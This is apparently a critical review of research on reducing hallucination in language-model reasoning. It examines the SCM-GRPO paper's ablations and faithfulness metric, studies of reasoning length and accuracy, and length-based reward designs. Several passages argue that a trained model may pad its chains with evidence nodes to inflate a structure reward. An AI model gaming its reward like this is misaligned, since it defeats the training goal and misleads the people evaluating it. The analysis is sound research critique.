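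With 171 claims and an accuracy near 75%, the standard error is about 3.3 percentage points, or between five and six claims. Removing the structure term cost two claims. Suppose the models with and without it agreed on the other 169. Two disagreements that both favour the same model are like two coin tosses that land the same way, which happens half the time. So this test gives no real evidence that the structure reward improves accuracy. (It doesn't rule out a modest benefit either, because the test is too small.)

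Without the length term, the model got 19 fewer claims right, a drop that is hard to attribute to chance. But training had broken down in that run, which Bu and colleagues describe as "Reward saturated, gradient vanishing". They also report that the reasoning expanded unchecked without length control. Padding would explain both, because the structure term rewards extra evidence nodes and, with no length penalty, the model can keep adding them. Eventually the tanh function flattens and every chain gets nearly the maximum structure reward. If the verdicts also agree, all the answers in a group get almost the same reward, and the model learns almost nothing more.

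If that is what happened, the length term was mostly limiting a problem that the structure term had created, and the result would be weak evidence about whether long chains cause errors in general. A run without either term would help to settle this, but the table doesn't include one.

The results for other length settings are hard to interpret too. Halving the length weight lost 11 claims, and so did raising it to 0.5. Bu and colleagues say that length "exploded" in the second case, which is strange for a stronger length penalty. Moving the interval from 80–160 tokens to 120–240 also lost 11 claims, but that change raises both limits, so a chain of 100 tokens now loses reward for being too short. Bu and colleagues tried no interval below 80–160 and none with only an upper limit, so their results don't show whether shorter chains would have done even better or whether the lower limit helps.

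Of the 17 configurations, eleven got 118 to 120 claims right, five got 127 to 129, and the failed run got 110. The group of eleven includes the run with no reward for correct verdicts, in which no part of the reward depended on whether the claim was true. One plausible explanation is that these eleven runs left accuracy roughly the same as it was after fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model's score on the same claims would test this, but the 73.33% that Bu and colleagues report for it can't be a score on 171 claims, because 125 right answers give 73.10% and 126 give 73.68%.

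All five runs in the upper cluster had a length weight of 0.2, the 80–160 interval and a reward of 10 to 40 for a correct verdict. The structure weight was zero in one run and half its usual value in another. If the clusters are real, reaching the upper one depended on the length settings and the correctness reward, but not on the structure reward.

These differences may be due to chance. The score fell by nine claims when the reward for a correct verdict was raised from 20 to 80, but the GRPO formula gives little reason to expect this. In groups where every verdict is correct, that reward cancels out whatever its size. In mixed groups, 20 points should already outweigh the other terms unless the length penalty is very steep. Two similar runs may therefore differ by about nine claims through chance alone. Each score seems to come from a single run, because it equals a whole number of claims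 and an average over several runs rarely would. There is no way to check how much the scores vary between repeats.

The best configuration's score of 75.44% is also likely to be partly luck, because Bu and colleagues identified that configuration by taking the highest of 17 noisy scores on these claims. The score is therefore a poor guide to how the configuration would do on new claims.

### More evidence nodes, but perhaps not more evidence

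The structure reward changed the reasoning chains. After GRPO, the model wrote more evidence nodes and fewer inferred nodes than after fine-tuning alone, and evidence nodes made up 88.7% of the total. The differences in node counts are too large to be due to chance (p < 10⁻³⁰), which is unsurprising because the reward directly favors this change.

The two extra reward terms, for structure and length, probably had a strong influence late in training. Bu and colleagues report a reward standard deviation of 0.259 after 1,700 steps. If a correct verdict earns 20 points, a group of eight answers with one wrong verdict has a standard deviation of about 6.6. If the 0.259 is an average over groups, the verdicts agreed in nearly all of them, and only structure and length could make the rewards differ within those groups.

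An evidence share of 88.7% means nearly eight evidence nodes for each inferred node. The Mayer graph in the previous section had three evidence nodes and two inferred ones, a share of 60%. Claims in these datasets need two to four documents. A document can supply more than one useful fact, but eight seems like a lot for most claims. Many chains may instead have almost no inferred nodes. In the output format that Bu and colleagues gave the teacher, the verdict has its own line after the inferred nodes, so a simple count might leave it out and find no inferred nodes. A high share could therefore come from padding the evidence or hiding the inferences, and neither would make the reasoning better grounded.

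The links suggest padding. Bu and colleagues also counted the paths in each graph. The fine-tuned model had 0.60 paths per node, which fell to 0.29 after GRPO. Each additional node came with about 0.64 more paths before GRPO and only 0.12 more afterwards. They call this "efficient evidence integration" because the model can add evidence without making the graph more complicated.

A less flattering interpretation is that the model never used most of the text it labelled as evidence. Suppose a path is a route along the links from an evidence node to the verdict. Every evidence node that contributes to the verdict must then start at least one path. Since 88.7% of nodes are evidence, there would be at least 0.887 paths per node if all of them contributed. The actual figure is 0.29, so at most about a third of the evidence nodes can lead to the verdict.

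This depends on what Bu and colleagues counted as a path. If they counted each structural function once, however many parents it lists, a low number could reflect fewer inferences. A program could settle the question by calculating the share of nodes in the graphs that have a route to the verdict, as the graph-based reward of Liu and colleagues does.

The extra nodes had little effect on accuracy, whatever they contain. The appendix that reports the change in structure also reports that accuracy rose from 69.16% to 70.35%. Bu and colleagues reasonably present this as evidence that simpler graphs don't hurt performance. The result is also consistent with the model reasoning much as before but writing its reasoning down differently.

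### Structural faithfulness is not truth

The paper's closest measure of hallucination is the "structural faithfulness rate", which Bu and colleagues report as above 95%. They introduce it as a test of whether each inferred node is grounded in its parents, but it only checks that a chain's links form a valid graph and that every inferred node comes after all the parents it names. It doesn't compare nodes with the documents, or inferences with the facts they supposedly follow from.

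The Curie chain from the first section would count as structurally faithful, even though its date for her first Nobel Prize is 1911 and the date in its passage is 1903. Its graph could have two evidence nodes, "The Eiffel Tower opened in 1889" and "Curie received her first Nobel Prize in 1911", and one inferred node, "The tower was already standing", with both as parents. The chain would pass because both parents are present and in the right order.

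One version of the paper makes the much stronger claim that the parent rule guarantees "hallucination-free" reasoning, but the Curie chain is a counterexample.

We also don't know that GRPO raised the rate, because Bu and colleagues don't report it for the fine-tuned model. Fine-tuning had already trained the model on chains with every parent in the right place, so the rate may have been just as high before GRPO. Writing fewer inferred nodes also makes the test easier to pass, since only inferred nodes have parents to check. Bu and colleagues cite the rate as evidence that the improvement comes partly from more valid intermediate reasoning, but without a baseline it can't show that the reasoning became more valid.

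Faithfulness hallucination would not have been especially hard to measure. Because the model is given the documents, human annotators or an entailment checker (a model that judges whether a passage supports a sentence) could check each evidence node against them and each inferred node against its parents. Comparing the error rates before and after GRPO would show whether unsupported steps became rarer. Reporting errors per chain as well as per node would prevent padding from making the result look better.

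### What the authors concede, and outside checks

Bu and colleagues name two limitations. The method depends partly on the quality of training data that another model wrote, and they haven't established how well it works on claims that need more than four hops. They don't discuss the size of the ablation test or the difference between a valid graph and a true one.

The abstract and lay summary on the conference website are more careful than parts of the paper. In them, Bu and colleagues say that the method improves accuracy over strong baselines and makes the reasoning easier to trace, but they don't say that hallucination fell. The claim about traceability is reasonable, because a person can check a labelled node with named parents more easily than a paragraph of free text, even when the node is wrong.

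The paper appeared at ICML 2026, a leading machine learning conference, so it passed peer review. As of early December 2026, there appear to be no public reviews, released code or independent replications. Anyone repeating the experiments from the paper alone would have to guess the values of the constants γ, δ and λ, which are unpublished.

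## Studies of reasoning length and error

SCM-GRPO penalises long reasoning chains on the theory that they are more likely to contain hallucinations. Bu and colleagues saw their teacher model's accuracy rise and then fall as its chains grew, and other researchers have found the same inverted-U curve in other models. But the curve doesn't show that length causes the errors, because hard questions tend to produce both long chains and wrong answers.

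### Accuracy at different lengths

In *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026) had four reasoning models solve each of 150 competition problems from the MATH-500 test three times. They sorted each model's 450 reasoning chains by length and split them into ten equal groups. The table shows six of those groups for two of the models.

| Group, by length | DeepSeek-R1, mean words | DeepSeek-R1, % correct | Qwen3-30B-Thinking, mean words | Qwen3-30B-Thinking, % correct |
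|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st (shortest) | 141 | 80.0 | 483 | 93.3 |
| 2nd | 192 | 91.1 | 652 | 100.0 |
| 4th | 322 | 93.3 | 1,674 | 77.8 |
| 7th | 758 | 84.4 | 2,901 | 71.1 |
| 9th | 2,580 | 62.2 | 4,961 | 68.9 |
| 10th (longest) | 4,525 | 44.4 | 8,898 | 84.4 |

DeepSeek-R1's accuracy peaks at 93.3% in the third and fourth groups and falls to 44.4% in the longest. Zhai and colleagues call the effect "essentially absent" in Qwen3-30B-Thinking because its longest group still scores 84.4%. That reading is generous, since the model's accuracy falls from 100% in the second group to 68.9% in the ninth, and the recovery in the longest group amounts to seven more correct chains out of 45.

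The contrast between the models may also come from the cap on output length. Zhai and colleagues capped each output at 8,192 tokens and don't explain how they scored chains that hit the cap. A chain that stops before its answer presumably counts as wrong, which would lower DeepSeek-R1's accuracy in the longest group. Qwen3's longest chains average 8,898 words, too many to fit in 8,192 tokens, so the cap apparently didn't apply to that model in the same way.

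The study mainly examined redundancy. The researchers cut off each correct chain after each step in turn and made the model answer at each point. A step is a paragraph, split further at words such as "wait" and "however". If the first correct answer comes after step k of N, the redundancy is 1 − k/N. It averaged between 61% and 93% across four models and two mathematics tests. In six of the eight combinations of model and test, the median chain needed only its first step for the model to answer correctly.

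This probably overstates the waste. Zhai and colleagues didn't test the models with no chain at all, so a model that could answer from the question alone would also appear highly redundant. Measured redundancy also depends heavily on which model reads the shortened chain. On MATH-500, Qwen3's redundancy was 90.9% when Qwen3 itself had to answer but 31.0% when GPT-4o mini did. They also measured only correct chains, so the result can't show that surplus steps cause errors.

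They also prove that, under an outcome reward, no model with a finite expected chain length is optimal. They assume that each step either makes progress or does nothing, so extra steps can't turn a right chain into a wrong one. The theorem may explain why chains get long, but if extra steps did cause wrong answers, the outcome reward would itself discourage them.

Rao, Han and Callison-Burch (2026), in *ThinknCheck*, found an inverted U between rationale length and performance in a task much closer to SCM-GRPO's. Their one-billion-parameter model reads a document, writes a rationale and decides whether the document supports a claim. On a test of 29,300 claims, it did best with rationales of medium length. With very short rationales it accepted too many claims, often because they reused the document's wording, and with very long rationales it rejected too many.

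Rao and colleagues state that length is not the cause. They point out that rationales are longer for harder claims and for claims that need more pieces of evidence. They also trained a version of the model to give only a verdict, and its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on supported and unsupported claims) was 57.5%, compared with 78.1% for the version that reasons first. Some reasoning therefore seems to help a lot, although the comparison may be unfair to the verdict-only version. On a second test, of scientific claims, that version scored 21.7%, while giving the same verdict every time would score 50%, so something other than weak reasoning must have gone wrong, perhaps the output format.

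### Confounding by difficulty

A confounder is a third factor that influences both of the things we are comparing. Its effect can be strong, as an invented example shows. Suppose a model answers 95 of 100 easy questions correctly and 50 of 100 hard ones, and the length of its reasoning chains makes no difference to its accuracy on either kind. But it writes long chains for 20 of the easy questions and 80 of the hard ones.

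| | Short chains, right / total | Long chains, right / total |
|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 76 / 80 (95%) | 19 / 20 (95%) |
| Hard questions | 10 / 20 (50%) | 40 / 80 (50%) |
| All questions | 86 / 100 (86%) | 59 / 100 (59%) |

Long chains look 27 points worse overall, even though length makes no difference on any individual question. A reward that made every chain short would not improve the model here, and it would make the model worse if the hard questions needed their long chains.

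Models write more when questions are harder, even when they make no mistakes. Su, Healey and colleagues (2025), in *Between Underthinking and Overthinking*, sampled ten chains per question from two small reasoning models. One of them, DeepScaler, averaged 1,691 tokens on the mathematics questions that both models got right all ten times, and 2,833 on the questions that only DeepScaler got right all ten times. DeepScaler made no errors on either set, so the extra length on the second set did not lower its accuracy.

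Comparing questions of similar difficulty might remove the confounding. MATH-500 grades its problems from 1 to 5, and Zhai and colleagues recalculated DeepSeek-R1's accuracy using only chains no longer than the median for their grade. Accuracy rose from 79.8% to 87.6%, which implies about 72% for the longer half, a gap of 16 points. Without adjusting for grade, accuracy is 88% for the shorter half of all chains and 71% for the longer half, a gap of 17 points. Adjusting for grade therefore hardly changes the gap. But the grades are broad, and a model may find one grade 5 problem far harder than another.

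### Several chains for the same question

Comparing chains for the same question is stricter because it keeps difficulty constant. In *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning*, Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025) sampled 20 chains per question from four open reasoning models. They compared the accuracy of the shortest chain, a random one and the longest, averaged over three mathematics competitions with 30 problems each.

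| Model | Shortest | Random | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|
| LN-Super-49B | 63.4 | 47.7 | 28.9 |
| R1-32B | 60.0 | 55.5 | 37.8 |
| QwQ-32B | 71.1 | 68.9 | 56.7 |
| R1-670B | 83.3 | 78.2 | 58.9 |

The longest chain did much worse in every case. Hassid and colleagues excluded chains that hit their token limit, so the limit can't explain this. The shortest chain beat a random one less consistently. On the 2025 AIME competition, QwQ-32B scored 66.7% with the shortest chain and 72.3% with a random one. Su and colleagues ranked their ten chains per question by length. The shortest was the most accurate for only one of four combinations of model and test, and the second or fourth shortest was the most accurate for the others.

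Hard questions still needed longer chains. R1-32B's correct chains on the hardest third of the competition problems averaged 14,400 tokens, more than the 13,700 its wrong chains averaged on the easiest third. A single length limit for all questions, like SCM-GRPO's, could not allow those correct chains while excluding the wrong ones. On the hardest third of a set of graduate-level science questions, correct chains were no shorter than wrong ones in any of the four models.

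Comparing chains for the same question controls for the question's difficulty, but how a chain begins can still affect both its length and its accuracy. Suppose a model attempts a problem ten times. Seven times it reads the problem correctly and gives the right answer in 1,000 tokens. Three times it misreads a condition, runs into contradictions, tries other approaches and gives a wrong answer after 3,000 tokens. The misreading caused both the errors and the extra length, so stopping those three chains at 1,000 tokens would not correct it.

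The chains that Hassid and colleagues collected fit this account. They counted words that suggest backtracking, such as "wait" and "alternatively". On the competition problems, R1-32B's correct chains contained an average of 95 such words, and its wrong chains 352. Correct chains generally had fewer of these words even when compared with wrong chains of similar length, although R1-670B was an exception in mathematics. This suggests that chains are long partly because the model has not found an approach that works.

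If short chains are more often right, whatever the reason, picking the shortest of several finished chains works. But training with a reward for shortness also changes how the model writes. GRPO compares chains for the same question, so the reward would at first tend to favour correct ones. The model can also learn to give the same wrong answer sooner, and then shortness no longer indicates that a chain is right.

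Two small experiments changed the length of reasoning directly. Zhai and colleagues stopped DeepSeek-R1's chains as soon as two consecutive steps mentioned the same final number. This cut the text by 68%, but accuracy fell from 72.5% to 32.5%, because the model often repeats an intermediate number before it has finished. Hassid and colleagues fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on the shortest of ten chains for each of 1,000 questions. It scored 57.9% on the 90 competition problems, a small gain over the 56.3% after training on random chains and 56.0% after training on the longest. If the shortest chains were also correct more often, as in their main experiment, the gain may have come from training on better answers.

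### Setting the thinking budget

Many newer models let the user set how much they reason before answering, which allows a more direct test because the same model can answer the same questions with different budgets. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, had 14 models answer factual questions from memory this way, and extended their experiments into March 2026. The tests were SimpleQA, FACTS Parametric and FRAMES. FACTS Parametric questions reflect what people commonly search for, and FRAMES questions combine several facts (for example, which Pink Floyd album came out in the year Picasso died).

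They report accuracy and hallucination separately, both as shares of all questions, and the rest are abstentions, where the model declines to answer. They told most models to answer only when sure. With that instruction, GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer more than 80% of questions, so they gave those two a prompt that didn't mention declining.

Turning reasoning on had large effects that differed greatly between models. The table gives SimpleQA percentages with reasoning off (or at GPT-5's minimal setting) and then at a low reasoning budget. The abstention column is the remainder.

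| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1 → 41.4 | 24.5 → 14.9 | 55.4 → 43.7 |
| GPT-5 mini | 15.0 → 22.1 | 82.4 → 40.6 | 2.6 → 37.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6 → 22.4 | 29.1 → 48.1 | 58.3 → 29.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0 → 25.9 | 37.5 → 46.3 | 39.5 → 27.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.8 → 3.3 | 77.1 → 30.0 | 19.1 → 66.7 |

GPT-5 attempted more questions and still gave fewer wrong answers. Qwen3-8B got no more questions right, but its hallucination rate fell by 47 points because it declined far more of them. Gemini 2.5 Flash became more accurate but also gave many more wrong answers, because it declined less often.

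Beyond a low budget, more reasoning barely improved accuracy. The reasoning of o4-mini grew more than eightfold with almost no change in accuracy on any test. Gemini 2.5 was the main exception, because its smallest budgets often cut its reasoning short.

Hallucination often rose with more reasoning effort. On SimpleQA, going from low to high effort raised it by 9 points for GPT-5, 12 for o3-mini, more than 15 for GPT-5 mini and 25 for gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI. It fell for two models, by 4 points for Grok-3 mini and by more than 12 for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B.

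Nearly all of these changes came from how often the models declined to answer. For gpt-oss-20b, 95% of the new hallucinations were on questions it had declined at low effort. For Grok-3 mini, 93% of the hallucinations that disappeared became refusals and 7% became correct answers. These percentages are high partly because small models know few SimpleQA answers, so they have few correct answers to gain or lose. Even so, more reasoning mainly changed whether the models answered, with gpt-oss-20b answering more often and Grok-3 mini less often.

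The chains suggest how longer reasoning can lead a model to answer a question it would otherwise decline. In one example, gpt-oss-20b declined a question at low effort. At high effort, its reasoning went from "maybe in 2005" to fair confidence in 2005, which was wrong, and included invented supporting details. Zhao and colleagues compare this to confirmation bias. They also report that wrong answers appear earlier at high effort, on average 17% of the way through the chain instead of 46%. But the high-effort chains were over eight times as long, so the wrong answer probably appeared later in tokens, though most of the added text came after it.

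Zhao and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why accuracy levels off. A model without access to new sources can't gain information about a fact by reasoning about it. If the answer is equally likely to be any of m options, and the trained model holds I units of information about it, then however long the model reasons,

P(not correct) ≥ 1 − (I + log 2) / log m.

A birthday has 365 options. If the model has no information about the person's birthday, I is 0 and the bound is 1 − 0.69/5.90, or about 88%. The bound is loose, since guessing would fail 99.7% of the time. The formula counts a refusal as a failure, so it limits accuracy but doesn't determine the hallucination rate, which depends on how often the model answers instead of refusing.

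Longer reasoning can reduce hallucination when the model can look things up. Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-5 mini 200 difficult research questions, with and without a search tool. With search, more reasoning raised accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and cut hallucination from 16.6% to 8.0%. Abstention fell slightly, from 42.2% to 39.0%, so the drop in hallucination did not come from declining more questions. Without search, nearly 20 times as much reasoning left accuracy unchanged and raised hallucination by over 10 percentage points.

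SCM-GRPO gives the model its documents, so the result from the search study is arguably the more relevant one. It goes against the idea that longer reasoning causes hallucination. However, a larger budget also let the model find more evidence, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of length. Like the other studies here, it graded only the final answers, not the reasoning steps.

### Shallow steps as a rival explanation

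Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) attribute hallucination to the kind of reasoning rather than its length in *Detection and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models*. A revised version appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR 2026 as *Mechanistic Detection and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models*. The details below are from the 2025 version.

Their measure, the reasoning score, depends on the model's internal activity. A language model processes each token through a stack of layers, and it is possible to calculate which next token the model would predict if it stopped at an earlier layer. Sun and colleagues compare the predictions at several later layers with the final one. For a step c, the score is

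R(c) = average over tokens and layers j of JSD(q_final, q_j),

where q_j is the set of next-token probabilities at layer j and JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. If the prediction hardly changes in the later layers, the score is low, and they call the step shallow pattern-matching. A higher score means deeper reasoning, except that they treat very high scores as overthinking.

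As a check, they added an irrelevant remark to each of 300 school mathematics problems. Steps had lower scores when GPT-4o judged that the remark had misled the model. In wrong chains, the score also fluctuated more in the first half, and later steps attended more to earlier steps that were shallow or overthought. They interpret this attention pattern as faulty backtracking, where the model returns to a bad step and builds on it.

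Sun and colleagues combined these signs into a detector and compared it with using length alone. The test set had one truthful and one hallucinated chain for each question, so hard questions couldn't contribute more of one kind than the other. Length scored between 0.52 and 0.60 and the detector between 0.65 and 0.80, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Length did better when the task was to rank several chains for the same question. The selection of chains may also have lowered length's score, because they kept only errors persuasive enough to mislead a reader and removed chains with obviously flawed reasoning, which may have included many of the longest.

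The detector results give only mixed support for the idea that depth prevents hallucination. The detector includes the chain's average reasoning score with a weight that can't be negative, so greater depth can only make it rate a chain as more hallucinated. In five of the six main comparisons, the best weight was zero.

GRPO-R, their training method, nevertheless rewards depth. It adds each step's depth score to that step's reward and subtracts the next step's depth score. Summing these rewards from a given step to the end of the chain cancels every depth score except that step's own, so each step is credited with the final reward plus its own depth score. To discourage overthinking, the method limits depth credit above a threshold. According to the main text, a step above the threshold gets no depth credit, whereas according to the appendix, its credit is capped at the threshold.

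The method as written also has a length effect that Sun and colleagues don't discuss. GRPO-R subtracts the group's mean step reward from every step before adding up the rewards. Ignoring depth, two correct chains of 4 and 8 steps have 12 step rewards between them. Two are 1 and ten are 0, so the mean is 1/6. The first step of the short chain gets 1 − 4/6 = +0.33, and the first step of the long chain gets 1 − 8/6 = −0.33. Dividing by the standard deviation makes these advantages +0.89 and −0.89. Ordinary GRPO would give both chains zero. If the code follows the formula, GRPO-R favours shorter correct chains as well as deeper steps, and comparing it with GRPO can't separate the two effects.

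Sun and colleagues trained two 1.5-billion-parameter models on 2,000 mathematics problems. The table shows percent accuracy for the stronger model, which was distilled from DeepSeek-R1. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions.

| | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | GPQA diamond | GPQA main | GPQA extended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 77.2 | 33.3 | 35.4 | 33.3 | 33.9 |
| GRPO | 77.0 | 33.3 | 35.9 | 33.5 | 35.9 |
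| GRPO-R | 78.8 | 36.7 | 41.4 | 37.1 | 35.7 |

The gain on AIME equals one problem out of 30. The three GPQA sets overlap, and GRPO-R gained 5.5 points over GRPO on the smallest but nothing on the largest. The other model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, improved slightly on most tests, but its GPQA scores stayed between 20% and 28%, about the same as guessing among four options.

The abstract says that the experiments demonstrate "reduced hallucination rates", but the training experiments measured only accuracy. Sun and colleagues don't report how often the models wrote hallucinated chains before and after GRPO-R, or whether their chains became shorter.

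## Length rewards that take no account of evidence

SCM-GRPO's length term is one of many length rewards, most of which aren't meant to reduce hallucination. Reasoning models can write thousands of tokens per question, which takes time and money. Since early 2025, researchers have added length terms to the outcome reward to reduce both, mostly in mathematics. Almost all of these rewards depend only on the chain's length and whether its answer is right, so they don't distinguish invented steps from grounded ones.

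### Four kinds of length reward

One approach is to let the user request a length. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, added an instruction such as "Think for 1,200 tokens" to each training question, with a random target between 100 and 4,000. The reward for a chain of n tokens is

r = c − α · |n_target − n|,

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α is 0.0003. A model that could answer in 300 tokens loses reward for not filling the other 900. In a second version, L1-Max, the target is only an upper limit:

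r = c · clip(α · (n_target − n) + 0.5, 0, 1)

The clip function keeps the value between 0 and 1. A right answer scores 0.5 if it is at the length limit, more if it is shorter and less if it is longer. Wrong answers score 0.

*INTELLECT-2* (2025) reuses the exact-length formula with the same α for a 32-billion-parameter model, but draws from a few fixed targets. For medical questions, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Med-U1*, give +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and add a bounded length term:

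r_length = clip(1 − |n_target − n| / α, −1, 1)

Here α is a much larger constant, related to the maximum output length.

A fixed interval needs no request from the user. Feng, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *Video-R1*, trained a model to answer questions about videos, with the reward

r = c + 0.2 if the answer is right and 320 ≤ n ≤ 512, and r = c otherwise.

SCM-GRPO's penalty grows with each token outside its interval, whereas here a correct answer outside the interval simply gets no bonus. *VidGuard-R1* (2025) uses the same interval, with a bonus of 0.1, to train a detector of AI-generated video.

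Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, reward shorter chains, but only among right answers:

r = c · (1 − α · σ((n − mean) / std))

The mean and standard deviation are calculated from the lengths of the right answers to the same question. A wrong answer scores 0. The sigmoid function σ rises from 0 to 1, so a right answer always scores more than 1 − α.

Finally, the reward can favour long chains on some questions and short ones on others. This is the idea behind CARE, a method that He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not to Think*, introduced. CARE splits each group of answers into a shorter and a longer half and compares their accuracy. The reward is

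r = c + d · n / n_max,

where d is +1 if the longer half is more accurate, −1 if the shorter half is, and 0 if they tie.

Suppose a model writes three chains for the Curie question from the first section, whose correct answer is yes. In the short chain (100 tokens), the model answers no. In the medium chain (400 tokens), it answers yes but gives the wrong date, 1911. In the long chain (1,600 tokens), it rereads the passage, finds the correct date, 1903, and answers yes. The table uses a target of 400 tokens for L1 and Med-U1, α = 2,048 for Med-U1, and α = 0.2 for Arora and Zanette's reward. It leaves out bonuses for correct formatting.

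| Reward | Short, wrong | Medium, right | Long, right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward only | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| L1, exact target | −0.09 | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| L1-Max | 0 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| Med-U1 | −0.15 | 2.00 | 1.41 |
| Video-R1 | 0 | 1.20 | 1.00 |
| Arora and Zanette | 0 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| CARE, d = −1 | −0.02 | 0.93 | 0.74 |
| CARE, d = +1 | 0.02 | 1.07 | 1.26 |

The outcome reward doesn't distinguish between the two right answers. Every length reward except CARE with d = +1 scores the one with the false date higher. L1-Max also gives the long chain a negative advantage, −0.35 in a group of these three, so training makes a right answer with the right date less likely. CARE needs an even number of chains, but these three suggest d = +1 because the only wrong answer is the shortest. CARE would then score the answer with the true date higher, but only by luck.

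If the false date had been in the long chain, most of these rewards would have favoured the chain without it. Their effect on hallucination therefore depends on whether long chains with right answers contain more false steps than short ones. The studies in the previous section didn't measure this.

### Targets and hard questions

L1's target length does not depend on the difficulty of the problem. When it had to meet the target exactly, L1 was about 1% less accurate than the same model trained similarly without length control. Aggarwal and Welleck found most of the loss on AIME, the hardest competition, where the unrestricted model could write very long reasoning chains. L1-Max, which can use fewer tokens than its target on easy problems, matched the unrestricted model's accuracy.

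Larger models may be harder to train to follow a length target. The small L1 model missed its targets by about 3% on average in mathematics and by 20–40% in other subjects. The INTELLECT-2 model did not learn to follow its length targets before training ended, and *INTELLECT-2* suggests that giving length more weight in the reward might have helped. In an experiment with arithmetic puzzles, *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports that only one of the length rewards it tried led the model to follow the target consistently. That reward allowed a margin around the target, and the margin narrowed from 600 tokens to 100 during training.

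Arora and Zanette's reward adapts to difficulty because it compares each right answer with other right answers to the same question, so a 3,000-token chain may count as short for a hard problem and long for an easy one. At α = 0.2, chains were 77% shorter on grade-school problems than after training without a length penalty, but only 22% shorter on AIME. Their 7-billion-parameter model also lost some accuracy, about one percentage point on the MATH test at α = 0.1 and two on AIME at α = 0.2, with further drops at α = 0.4.

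A tight length budget can reduce accuracy much more. *StartLux-Decision* (2026) reports a "pair accuracy" of 52.9% on decisions that require calculation when the length penalty starts at 512 tokens, 59.2% when it starts at 2,048, and 61.7% with no penalty. Without the penalty, however, about a third of the reasoning chains reached the 4,096-token limit before finishing.

Feng and colleagues had the opposite problem. Without the interval bonus, their video model's chains became shorter and its average performance fell, so the useful part of the interval may have been its lower limit.

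He and colleagues dispute the common assumption that harder questions always need longer chains. They sampled 64 chains per question from three Qwen3 models. Length made little difference to accuracy on questions that a model nearly always or almost never got right. On questions it got right between 25% and 75% of the time, accuracy peaked near the average length of the right answers and was lower for shorter or longer chains. The inverted U from the previous section may therefore come mainly from moderately difficult questions.

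CARE uses this by changing the direction of the length term from question to question. If the answers in a group are all right or all wrong, the two halves tie and the length term disappears. That avoids the problem from the first section, where a small bonus determines the whole update in such groups. On four mathematics tests, CARE raised Qwen3-4B's average accuracy to 57.4% with 6,907 tokens, compared with 54.8% and 7,767 tokens for GRPO with only an outcome reward.

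But the direction is noisy, because with 16 answers, a single extra mistake in one half can determine it. When He and colleagues recalculated the direction from random subsets of eight of the same answers, it matched the full group's direction only about 74% of the time, excluding ties in the full group. Two independent groups would presumably agree less often. And when the shorter half is more accurate, the longer chains may have failed because of an early misreading, as in the previous section's example.

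### When training collapses

Length rewards sometimes destroy the ability they are supposed to make cheaper. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, trained the small model Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics with several rewards of the form

r = c + 0.3 · c · (1 − n/N) − β · (1 − c) · (1 − n/N),

where N is the maximum length. The middle term is a bonus for short right answers, and β sets the size of the length term for wrong answers. The table shows results on the MATH-500 test after 1,200 training steps.

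| Run | Accuracy (%) | Mean tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 88.8 | 5,553 |
| β = 0, first run | 84.4 | 2,255 |
| β = 0, second run | 59.6 | 591 |
| β = 0.01 | 65.8 | 901 |
| β = 0.05 | 61.8 | 991 |
| β = 0.10 | 66.2 | 1,453 |

Lee and colleagues conclude that penalising wrong answers for their length causes the collapse. They argue that in groups with both right and wrong answers, the penalty steadily pushes wrong chains to become shorter. In groups where every answer is wrong, only length distinguishes the chains, so it determines the whole update.

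Their own formula doesn't fit this account. The factor 1 − n/N is largest for short chains, so the last term penalises short wrong answers most. At β = 0.10, a wrong answer loses 0.088 if it has 1,000 tokens and 0.002 if it has 8,000. Training on it would therefore favour longer wrong answers, unless the printed formula has the wrong sign.

They also report that all 8 methods with a length term on wrong answers collapsed, compared with 1 of the 6 without one. Those counts add up to 14 methods, but they describe only 11 configurations. One method that collapsed, the older GRPO-LEAD, gives every wrong answer −1 regardless of length, according to their list of formulas. The clearest support for their explanation is a reward of c − 0.3 · n/N, which penalises long wrong answers and left the model with 68.0% accuracy and chains of 561 tokens. But that reward penalises long right answers just as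 much, so the result doesn't show which penalty caused the damage.

The bonus for short right answers seems at least as likely a cause. All the collapsed runs in the table used it, including the one with β = 0. Arora and Zanette trace the danger to the effect described in the first section, in which dividing by the standard deviation cancels the bonus's weight when every answer in a group is right. These groups are common on easy questions. If a model gets a question right 98% of the time, 72% of its groups of 16 contain no mistakes. When Arora and Zanette trained with this division, length and accuracy both fell sharply, so they left the division out of their method.

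Lee and colleagues overstate the same effect when they say that the advantage can grow to infinity as the lengths in a group become similar. In a group of 16 answers, no advantage can exceed √15, or about 3.9. The problem is that the advantages don't shrink as the differences in length do, so a difference of five tokens between right answers can have as much influence as a difference of 500.

A length term on wrong answers also doesn't always lead to collapse. L1 with exact targets and CARE both have one. L1's term pulls chains towards a target length instead of towards zero, and SCM-GRPO's interval does the same when a chain is too short. CARE's term vanishes when the answers are all correct or all wrong.

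Training can also break down in other ways. He et al. tried a reward of c − n/n_max on Qwen3-4B. The chains at first became shorter without losing accuracy, but later grew again, mainly because the wrong ones got longer. They suspect that the model was losing its ability to finish a valid solution. The opposite reward, c + n/n_max, made chains longer, but the extra text became increasingly repetitive later in training.

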